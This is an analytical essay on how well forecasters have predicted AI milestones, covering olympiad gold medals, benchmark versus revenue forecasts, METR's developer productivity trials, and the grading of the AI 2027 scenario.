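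In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported a silver-medal score after its AlphaProof system and a separate geometry program solved four of that year's six problems. Manifold seems to attribute a 20-point rise in its forecast to an article that leaked the result and a 30-point rise to the announcement. By early 2025, traders put the probability of gold at 81 to 85 percent, and one of them remarked on how much the mood had changed in a year.

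The price later fell, and was 45 percent at some point before the July 2025 contest. A second market with looser rules, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, was at 52 percent. Two developments may explain the fall. Some traders had hoped that a new model could settle the bet by solving the 2024 problems, but Christiano ruled in a comment on the Manifold market that only the 2025 contest would count. Also, in March 2025, no model did well at first on the USAMO, the American olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO.

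Metaculus had asked a stricter question since 2021, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*. The median forecast was July 2026 when 281 people had made forecasts and August 2026 when 296 had. The 2025 result couldn't resolve this question because neither winning system was open source. Around the time of that contest, forecasters expected a publicly available language model to reach gold in January 2026 and an open-source system to do so in June 2026, according to Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023).

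The dispute over rules also affected people's money. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a market with about $1 million in trades, was decided using the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. People paid 99.9 cents for a share worth a dollar if no AI won gold by the end of 2025. A price like this is almost no evidence of how good traders thought AI was at mathematics.

The International Olympiad in Informatics, a similar contest in programming, also produced an early milestone. The question about it in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric 2022) resolved on 3 February 2025. Metaculus had at one point shown a median of February 2026 and a 25th percentile of 26 March 2025, although only about 40 people had made a forecast.

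### The results in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced in July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and three former IMO medalists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. DeepMind had cooperated with the IMO. An informal check partly supports both claims. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, someone who grades for the contest judged that both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 would most likely get full marks.

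Neither company met the conditions of the Grand Challenge. As members of the Lean community (2025) pointed out, the proofs were not in Lean and nobody outside the companies could reproduce them. Christiano's rules for the bet were more lenient. He accepted proofs in ordinary language, and he let companies grade their own work as long as the grading looked defensible. One success among a hundred companies would be enough, but a company couldn't make many attempts and report only the best. Christiano conceded, and the Manifold market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

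His forecast about the hardest problem turned out better. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement), in which case he counted problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, and neither company's system solved it.

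AI systems met that standard too a year later. After the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said their models had scored 42 out of 42, a perfect score that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, and that Xiaohongshu said the AI solutions went to the IMO organisers for grading. Deedy Das, an American investor, reported perfect scores for four more models, but Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents had graded those answers.

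### How a medal cutoff enlarges a forecasting error

Burnham argues in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the 2025 gold medals showed little new capability. He relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The ratings are the judgement of one person, though a respected one.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Difficulty rating | Solved by both systems? |
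|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The IMO usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025 five of the problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or less, as in only one other year since 2000, and the sixth was one of the three hardest in that period. AI systems could already solve problems like the first five. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The systems therefore needed no new ability to win gold, and the sixth problem was too hard to show whether they had improved a lot or a little.

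Burnham thinks the medals showed better reliability. Each system submitted one answer per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap. No program can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language, so the result is evidence that training can work where answers are hard to verify, including outside mathematics.

His own forecast shows how much the wording of a threshold can matter. Shortly before the contest, he gave only a 5 percent chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or produce a really creative solution. Both models solved problem 3, so the forecast was badly wrong as worded, but problem 3 is usually hard and in 2025 it was only of medium difficulty. He had also given AlphaProof a 70 percent chance of gold if DeepMind released a result for it, but he mainly expected language models to solve three problems and win a bronze or silver medal.

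A simple model shows how such luck can make a forecast wrong by years. Suppose an AI system solves every problem up to a certain difficulty rating and none above it. At the 2025 contest, a system at level 20 would have solved four problems and missed gold, while any system from level 25 to level 45 would have won gold with the same score. In an invented but more typical contest, with problems rated 5, 10, 20, 25, 35 and 45 and a gold cutoff of five problems, a system would need level 35. If AI reached level 25 in July 2025 and gained five points a year, it would not win gold at the typical contest until July 2027.

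A forecaster in October 2022 who predicted all of this progress correctly and assumed an ordinary contest would have forecast gold in July 2027. The error ratio would be 2.7 ÷ 4.7, or about 0.57, even though the forecaster had made no mistake about AI. Real systems don't have such a clean cutoff (AlphaProof solved a problem with a rating of 40 while failing easier ones), but because the contest is annual, a small shortfall still means a wait of at least a year.

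By Christiano's account of the bet, he had thought AI might manage geometry, a few standard types of algebra and number theory, and the easiest problem of each day, but not hard combinatorics. He estimated that those skills are enough for gold in 10 to 20 percent of years. If the contests are independent, a system with those skills would have a 34 to 59 percent chance of winning gold at least once in four contests. The 2025 results fit fairly well with his view of what AI could do. A former member of another olympiad's jury had warned him in 2022 that a specialised system might have scored 35 points at the 2015 contest without being anywhere near able to solve the hardest problem.

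Luck can also delay a milestone. AlphaProof and its partner program missed gold in 2024 with 28 points, a score that would have earned gold in three of the ten contests before 2025. But they took two to three days, so even a gold score wouldn't have counted under human time limits.

Judging by the 2026 scores, luck can explain only part of the tournament's error. A perfect score doesn't depend on the gold cutoff, and it came 3.7 years after the forecasts closed. If participants had given the same median dates for a perfect score, the error ratios would be about 0.5 for the experts and 0.3 for the superforecasters. They would presumably have given later dates for a harder target, making the ratios even lower. An easy set of problems in 2025 may have brought gold forward by about a year, but the superforecasters' median was off by nearly ten years.

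### Comparison with AlphaGo

The Olympiad forecasts resemble those made before AlphaGo's 2016 match with Lee Sedol. Coulom's long-range guess about Go has an error ratio of about 0.2, similar to that of the superforecasters' 2022 forecast of an Olympiad gold. Just before each event, crowds gave AlphaGo about a 65 percent chance of winning and AI about a 50 percent chance of an Olympiad gold, so neither late forecast was badly wrong.

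The late forecasts were easier in one respect, because people who forecast years ahead also had to guess whether a company would make a serious attempt. By March 2016 forecasters knew that DeepMind had built a strong Go program and when it would play, and by July 2025 they knew that large companies were working on olympiad mathematics.

Developers also knew more than the forecasters. DeepMind beat the European Go champion in October 2015 but didn't announce it until January 2016. In a 2025 announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said it had won gold with an "experimental research model" and wouldn't release anything that good at mathematics for several months. In an independent test of the 2025 problems, the best public model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in its best attempts solved problem 3 and got partial credit on two easier problems. Anyone who judged the chances of gold by trying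 public models was testing weaker systems than the ones that won.

Secrecy explains much less of the long-range error. A company might hide a model for a few months, but the tournament's two median forecasts were too late by about 4.5 and 9.5 years.

### The Putnam forecast

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included a harder mathematical target: performing as well as the best entrants in the Putnam, the leading competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. The median answer was 35 years, or 2051. An IMO gold medal requires only matching the top twelfth of contestants, so a system that wins one may still fall short of the best Putnam entrants.

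The forecast is still very likely to be far too late. Its error ratio will be below 0.5 if AI matches the best entrants before the end of 2033. If the systems with perfect Olympiad scores could already match them in July 2026, the ratio is at most 0.29. Public results may not show when AI reaches that level. Burnham noticed in 2025 that DeepMind had published nothing about AlphaProof on the Putnam, and he couldn't tell whether the company had found further progress too expensive, had failed, or had lost interest.

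## The same forecasters on scored and unscored targets

Forecasters badly underestimated AI progress on MATH and at the Olympiad, but this doesn't show that scoring caused the errors. The forecasts covered a few years in which language models improved very quickly, and the forecasters may have underestimated AI at everything. A better check is to compare the same forecasters' predictions for scored and unscored targets over the same dates. If scoring makes milestones come early, forecasters should underestimate progress more on scored targets than on unscored ones.

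Two sets of forecasts allow a rough version of this check, with opposite results. In a Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other things. In a survey about 2025, respondents predicted benchmarks fairly well but badly underestimated revenue.

### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for the forecasters. The 111 questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared those answers with the platform's combined forecast when each question closed.

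| Kind of question | Example | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics processors | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield by a given date | Expected too much |
| Economy | Market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but within the range of chance |

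Prieto calculated the percentile at which each outcome fell in the forecast distribution, with higher percentiles always meaning faster progress than forecast. If forecasters have no bias and give ranges of the right width, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. Across all 69 questions, his statistical test detected no departure from an even spread. But the test isn't very sensitive. With 69 unrelated questions, it detects a problem only if the share of results below some percentile differs from the expected share by at least about 16 percentage points.

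An even spread can also result from two biases that cancel out, and Prieto found signs of this when he separated the four kinds of question. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average benchmark percentile did not overlap with those for computing power or publications, and overlapped with the one for economic questions by only two percentage points. In a regression, the benchmarks differed from each of the other groups with a p-value below 0.01.

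The pattern fits the scoring view, but Prieto had doubts about that reading. Some of the computing questions concerned the TOP500, a list of the fastest supercomputers. Most of those machines run numerical simulations rather than AI, and some of the fastest have no graphics processors. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, in what he considered a different era.

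The largest misses were spread over computing power, the economy, and text and image benchmarks, and Prieto saw no obvious common cause. Unlucky timing doesn't explain them, because he found none that resembled the 2022 MATH result, where the record was broken on the day the forecasts resolved.

Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus asked Prieto how likely it was that the split between benchmark questions and the rest was a statistical artefact, and how likely the same bias was to appear in a new set of benchmark questions. Prieto replied that he was about 80 percent confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress so far, which is less confident than his p-values might suggest. He gave no figure for new questions because he thought forecasters had probably learned to expect more progress, as he had.

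He was less confident in the other biases, partly because those groups had fewer questions. The biggest misses on computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics processors, which he attributed to supply problems after the pandemic and to demand from cryptocurrency miners. Without that jump, forecasters might have been roughly right about computing power, and the contrast with benchmarks would have been smaller.

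### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and they expected much faster AI progress than most people do. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

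The table compares the median forecasts with the results, as Epoch AI reports them. Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result, and about a third did. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Target | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
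| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

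On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81 percent of the time on average, almost exactly as often as they should. Only 58 percent of the 111 revenue ranges did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the revenue ranges were checked against the same result. If revenue had grown a little more slowly, many of the ranges that missed would have contained it.

The OSWorld result is less firm than the others. Epoch AI first reported it as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6 percent. The benchmark's developers also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data, so the target can change during a forecast and scores from different months are hard to compare.

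If the scoring view is right, people who expect AI soon will forecast useful results too early. These respondents expected AI soon and were about right on most of the benchmarks, but revenue grew faster than they forecast. If it grew at a steady rate from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, it passed their forecast of $16 billion after about seven months instead of twelve, an error ratio of roughly 0.6.

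Someone who holds the scoring view could reply that revenue isn't the same as usefulness, since a chatbot can attract millions of subscribers and still be unable to replace an employee. This is a fair point, but it leaves the view with little support from the survey. Epoch AI thinks the results largely support Patel's claim that models become impressive faster than they become useful, with revenue as a possible exception. Public concern was lower than forecast, but people can find a product useful without worrying about it, so that result is weak evidence about usefulness.

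### Numbers that don't measure a capability

Market values, paper counts and revenue are as easy to look up as a MATH score, so forecasters must have erred in different directions because of what the numbers measure, not because some targets lacked an agreed number. A benchmark score measures what a system can do, while revenue measures what customers pay for it. The price of a graphics processor depends on factories and competing buyers, and a company's market value depends on interest rates as well as its technology.

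None of these is an open-ended capability such as running a research project. Both studies compare scored capabilities with numbers that don't measure a capability, but the comparison that matters for automated research is between scored and unscored capabilities. The 2022 tournament's questions about hydrogen and carbon capture also provide little evidence about skills that nobody has scored.

The survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings come closer. At the time, OpenAI used written descriptions to rate its models low, medium, high or critical on several risks. A model would rate high on weapons, for example, if it could meaningfully help anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threat. Although the company also runs tests, such a rating requires judgement about what someone could do with the model.

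The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, a 65 percent chance that it would do the same for its model autonomy rating, and a 30 percent chance of a high rating on weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. If the probabilities were right and the three ratings were unrelated, all three would happen about 12 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of more progress than expected on targets without an agreed score, since there are only three answers and they are related.

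The results were hard to agree on. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and a month later Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the weapons question unanswerable. Epoch AI later counted the question as a yes because it judged that GPT-5.2 met the original description. A fourth question, about persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

### Starting figures and wording

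Some of the errors came from the information that respondents received. AI Digest told them that the best Cybench score so far was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent with OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to the correct figure would have produced a forecast of 72 percent and halved the error.

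The starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion, was also outdated. By December 2024 the three companies were probably earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times its starting level. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give $21.8 billion. The result would then have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times, so the outdated figure accounts for about half of this miss too.

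On SWE-bench Verified, the starting figure may have been too high. OpenAI reported 71.7 percent for its o3 model in December 2024, but Binksmith and colleagues note that this score allowed five attempts at each problem, while their question counted only one. Under the question's rule, the record that month was 62 percent. A respondent who expected a gain of 16 points would have forecast 88 percent from the first figure and 78 percent, slightly below the result, from the second. Other respondents started from 55 percent, so the mismatch in scoring rules can't be the whole explanation, but it may have helped turn a small underestimate into an overestimate.

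The revenue question was also easy to misread. It asked for annualized revenue, meaning December's revenue multiplied by twelve, which in a growing company is much higher than the total for the year. Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, writes in Planned Obsolescence that she took the question to mean the full-year total, and that total revenue for 2025 came close to her figure. She doubts that this caused her error, because she thinks she just multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth rate. Among 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly used annualized revenue and two clearly used the full year. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify. Misreading may therefore have caused some of the error, but it was probably not the main cause.

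These problems all arise when a forecaster starts from a wrong or outdated number. This can happen with a test or with a company's accounts, so whether the target has a score is not the cause.

### The period

OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, so the survey shows unusually clearly how timing affects a forecast. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. Both groups forecast the same target for the same deadline, and their answers were at most seven weeks apart.

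The combined median of 40 percent is therefore close to the result of 40.7 partly by luck, because it mixes forecasts from one group that were far too low with forecasts from another that were somewhat too high. FrontierMath would look like strong evidence that people underestimate progress on benchmarks if AI Digest had closed the survey in mid-December, and like evidence against that if the survey had opened after Christmas.

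Forecasters' rankings also depended on when they answered. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 people in the 2025 survey, but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3. Most of the people who ranked above him overall answered after the o3 news.

The direction of error also changes over longer periods. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. He also looked at a smaller series of questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, and found no bias across the 34 that had resolved. People then underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2024, a group with unusually high expectations was nearly right on several benchmarks.

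A period of fast progress can explain why most of the benchmark errors of 2021 and 2022 are in the same direction. But one group of people, answering at the same time, underestimated benchmarks and overestimated other things. The period can explain that only if it affected targets differently. In one example from the tournament, language models improved during the same years that graphics processors were in short supply.

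Censoring could have distorted the tournament too. In June 2023, 42 of the 111 questions still had no clear answer, probably including many of those that looked furthest ahead. Prieto found that forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, but he couldn't test forecasts made earlier than that. The problem is milder than in the 2016 survey of researchers, because a question about the best score on a fixed date can be answered whether progress is fast or slow. The AI Digest survey avoided it almost entirely, because all its questions had the same deadline.

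### The forecaster

If some people underestimate AI in general, their forecasts should be too low for both tests and revenue. Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on most tests and too low on revenue, and her test forecasts for the following year seemed to be too low.

Forecasters' views about the long term were only weakly related to their accuracy. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small gap between them was well within the range of chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risks.

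The choice of panel matters more for the direction of the errors. AI Digest's readers were about right on several benchmarks for 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel later expected very slow progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks were different. Still, a group selected for its interest in fast AI progress is less likely to underestimate it, so one group's record of errors can't simply be applied to another.

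Overconfidence appears across targets of every kind. In late 2024, Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, on subjects including laundry robots, the valuations of AI companies and the performance of AI in programming contests (*AI forecasting retrospective*, 2025). He asked for ranges with a 90 percent chance of containing the result. It was too early to check them, but many ranges for the programming question didn't overlap, so at most half could be right. He found the same overconfidence in every question.

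Prieto noticed a related problem in the tournament. When forecasters expected too much progress, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. With ranges of the right width, it should have fallen between the 10th and 50th about four times as often as below the 10th. Ranges that are too narrow make errors in both directions look more dramatic, and a reader who remembers only the dramatic errors on tests could mistake the effect of narrow ranges for a bias about tests.

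### Why several benchmarks can count as one observation

The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey aren't independent checks. OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the reported record on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent and on FrontierMath from 2 to about 24 percent, so anyone who hadn't expected a model like o3 was wrong about both for the same reason.

Suppose each of five benchmark scores has an even chance of beating its forecast. If the benchmarks are unrelated, all five will beat their forecasts only one time in 32, so seeing this happen would be good evidence of a bias. But if all five scores depend on whether a laboratory finds one new training method, either all of them will beat their forecasts or none will. All five will then do so half the time, and the result is no more informative than one benchmark beating its forecast.

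Most cases fall between these extremes. If *n* errors each have the same variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*

For independent errors, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ² ÷ *n*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent errors that would be equally informative:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

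With a correlation of 0.5 between them, five benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A hundred provide only as much as just under two, because each new benchmark mostly duplicates information from the others.

Correlation between questions can change the result of a test like Prieto's. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 benchmark questions have an average outcome percentile of 65 instead of the expected 50. If the questions are independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 50. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 20 questions carry only about as much information as three independent ones, and chance would produce such a gap more than one time in three.

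Metaculus makes the same point about its tournaments in general. Each tournament has a single topic, so its questions are correlated by design, and an analyst who treats them as independent risks overstating the significance of the results. Prieto's intervals and p-values come from methods that normally assume independence, so the split he found is probably less certain than they suggest. The same caution applies to his other groups, since a single rise in the price of graphics processors could have made several forecasts of computing power wrong at once.

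The bias could still be real even though the errors are correlated. If forecasters regularly fail to expect new methods, they will repeatedly underestimate progress on whole groups of benchmarks. Evidence for this comes mainly from periods with different new methods, because more tests affected by the same model add little. By that standard, the benchmark record since 2021 contains only a few separate observations, since Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the later part of the Metaculus tournament all cover the same rise of language models.

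### How much the score explains

A score probably makes forecasts more accurate, because it gives people a series of past results to extend. Epoch AI suspects that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data about them. But better data should reduce errors in both directions, so it doesn't explain why scored milestones would come earlier than forecast.

If the score is the explanation, the same people should underestimate tests more than other targets. The Metaculus tournament is the best evidence that they do, though half of that contrast comes from forecasts of things other than capabilities, and a chip shortage upset some of those. In the AI Digest survey, the largest underestimate was for revenue, which isn't a test. Forecasters in the 2016 survey mostly expected AI to master games too soon and writing and coding too late. The three cases don't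 agree, and the 2016 survey, the only one that compares capabilities with each other, is evidence against the score as the explanation.

New methods that forecasters didn't expect explain more of the record. They account for the errors on MATH and MMLU, the large change in FrontierMath forecasts after o3, and the tendency of errors to cluster. They could also account for part of the revenue miss, if better models brought in more customers. Scoring may still have an effect of its own, since companies work hard to raise scores that people watch, but any such effect is too small or irregular to show clearly in these data.

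The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey, which closed on 25 January, will provide another comparison. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI adds to what people can do. The organisers can score it only after the year ends. For 2026, Cotra's median forecast for annualized revenue is $110 billion, with a 60 percent chance that it will be between $60 billion and $300 billion.

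The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could eventually offer a longer test. Besides forecasting LiveCodeBench Pro, the panelists have predicted what share of new hires at 15 large technology companies will have a year of experience or less in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The results will show whether people who underestimated AI's progress on a programming test also misjudged its effect on programmers' jobs. Hiring also depends on budgets and managers, so even this would be an indirect test of whether forecasters underestimate what AI can do on unscored tasks.

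## Forecasts of automated AI research and what scored targets imply for them

AI systems have not fully automated AI research, but a few forecasts about parts of that work can now be scored. Programmers and experts expected AI to speed up experienced programmers before it did. Progress in 2025 also fell short of a well-known scenario about automated research. But people who predicted how AI agents would handle a research project underestimated the agents' engineering. These results are too few to work out a correction for forecasts of full automation. Corrections borrowed from chess and the Mathematical Olympiad don't help, because they give dates about fifteen years apart.

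### Why automated research is hard to score

A MATH problem has an answer before any model attempts it, whereas researchers often settle on their question as they work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) names several steps in research that an agent can't master just by raising a score: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and noticing when an approach has failed and the work should start over. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about automated research has to decide in advance which of these steps the AI must do alone.

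Judging research is slow, and experts disagree about its quality. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review, according to Kirgis and colleagues. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can do good research. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. The AI Scientist-v2 system's developers entered three of its papers in a conference workshop in 2025, and one passed review.

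Each company also picks its own measure. OpenAI reports how long its agents work and how often they succeed, while Anthropic rates how much of each kind of work its Claude models do. Nobody has a way to put these measures on one scale. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, conclude in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't good enough for forecasting automated research. Almost all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

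Forecasters often resort to predicting test scores instead of predicting the automation of AI research directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, the programming test on which the experts expected slow progress, because it regards hard coding tasks as a useful indicator of AI's ability to improve AI. Chan and colleagues warn that such data may not reflect how much research AI has automated.

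### A speed-up that came later than forecast

The best test of a forecast about useful work is a randomized trial of AI coding tools that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

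| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| The programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, after the work | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

METR paid the outside experts for accuracy, but their forecasts were worse than the programmers'. The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, so they could broadly tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would change those times.

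The estimate the programmers gave afterwards matters most for forecasts of unscored targets. Someone who underestimates a MATH score finds out when a company publishes a higher one, but these programmers finished the work still believing that AI had saved them a fifth of their time. If METR had checked their forecasts with a questionnaire instead of an experiment, it would have concluded that they were nearly right.

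Becker and colleagues caution against generalizing from the slowdown. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had very high standards. The programmers knew the projects well, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Beginners, or people starting a new project, might have gained a lot from the same tools.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help, cutting task time by an estimated 18 percent for ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for 47 new ones (from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) (METR 2026). Both estimates are uncertain, since their intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*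 (2026), a separate analysis of the data, estimates a 6 percent speed-up across the whole sample.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

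If 18 percent is about right for the returning group, those programmers got, within about a year, most of the speed-up they had forecast. When METR tested the forecast, it found a slowdown instead, but the forecast may have been only a few months too early. The error seems much worse when described by its direction than by its timing, and the intervals are too wide to tell which description is fairer.

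Questionnaires give much larger effects. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, engineers and founders, and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart ten times faster, but would never have thought the chart worth building without AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

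Respondents also put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be correct. But METR's own staff, who know about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Of the seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions, METR could look up the public work of two and is confident that both were exaggerating.

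The median respondent forecasts a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to ask the same people the same questions again, which would show whether their impressions match their forecast, but not whether those impressions are right.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own coding, and then their research, during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

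The error ratio is 1 divided by the pace. Something that moves at 65 percent of the expected speed takes 1 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5, times as long as expected. The ratio depends on how the graders combine their predictions. Averaging by category, which the graders prefer, gives a pace of 58 to 66 percent, or a ratio of 1.5 to 1.7. Counting each prediction separately gives a median pace of 84 percent, or a ratio of about 1.2. The group's later estimate of 70 to 90 percent implies a ratio of 1.1 to 1.4.

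In every version, milestones arrive later than forecast, unlike in most forecasts of MATH scores or Olympiad gold. But this isn't a clean comparison of scored and unscored targets, because the graded quantities include measurable trends of the kind forecasters underestimated elsewhere. *AI 2027* also predicted much faster progress than Hypermind's contestants did, so progress could fall short of its forecast and still be faster than almost everyone else predicted.

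The prediction closest to automated research was about uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies. A reply under the post, apparently by one of the graders, says that they now put uplift in late 2025 at about the level they had previously assumed for early 2025 (AI Futures Project). Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters think AI already makes a company 20 percent faster and expect 40 percent a year later. If the true figures are 0 and 20 percent, the growth matched the forecast, but a grader who looks only at the final level will see no progress. The reply suggests that this may have made the grade unfairly harsh. An outdated starting figure caused a similar problem for the revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey. The organizers could correct that figure from company accounts, but no such accounts exist for uplift.

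*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that at 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders don't assume that pace will hold for the rest of the scenario. They expect a later date because they think computing power and staff numbers will grow more slowly.

### What the companies report

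In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

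If OpenAI's announcement is taken at face value, the error ratio is about 1. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because OpenAI chose the goal, did the work, defined success and announced the result in the month it had named. An outside forecaster would have had to predict how the company would judge its own system.

OpenAI also says that in the six months before the report, people stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours work that is easy to check, such as code that either runs or doesn't.

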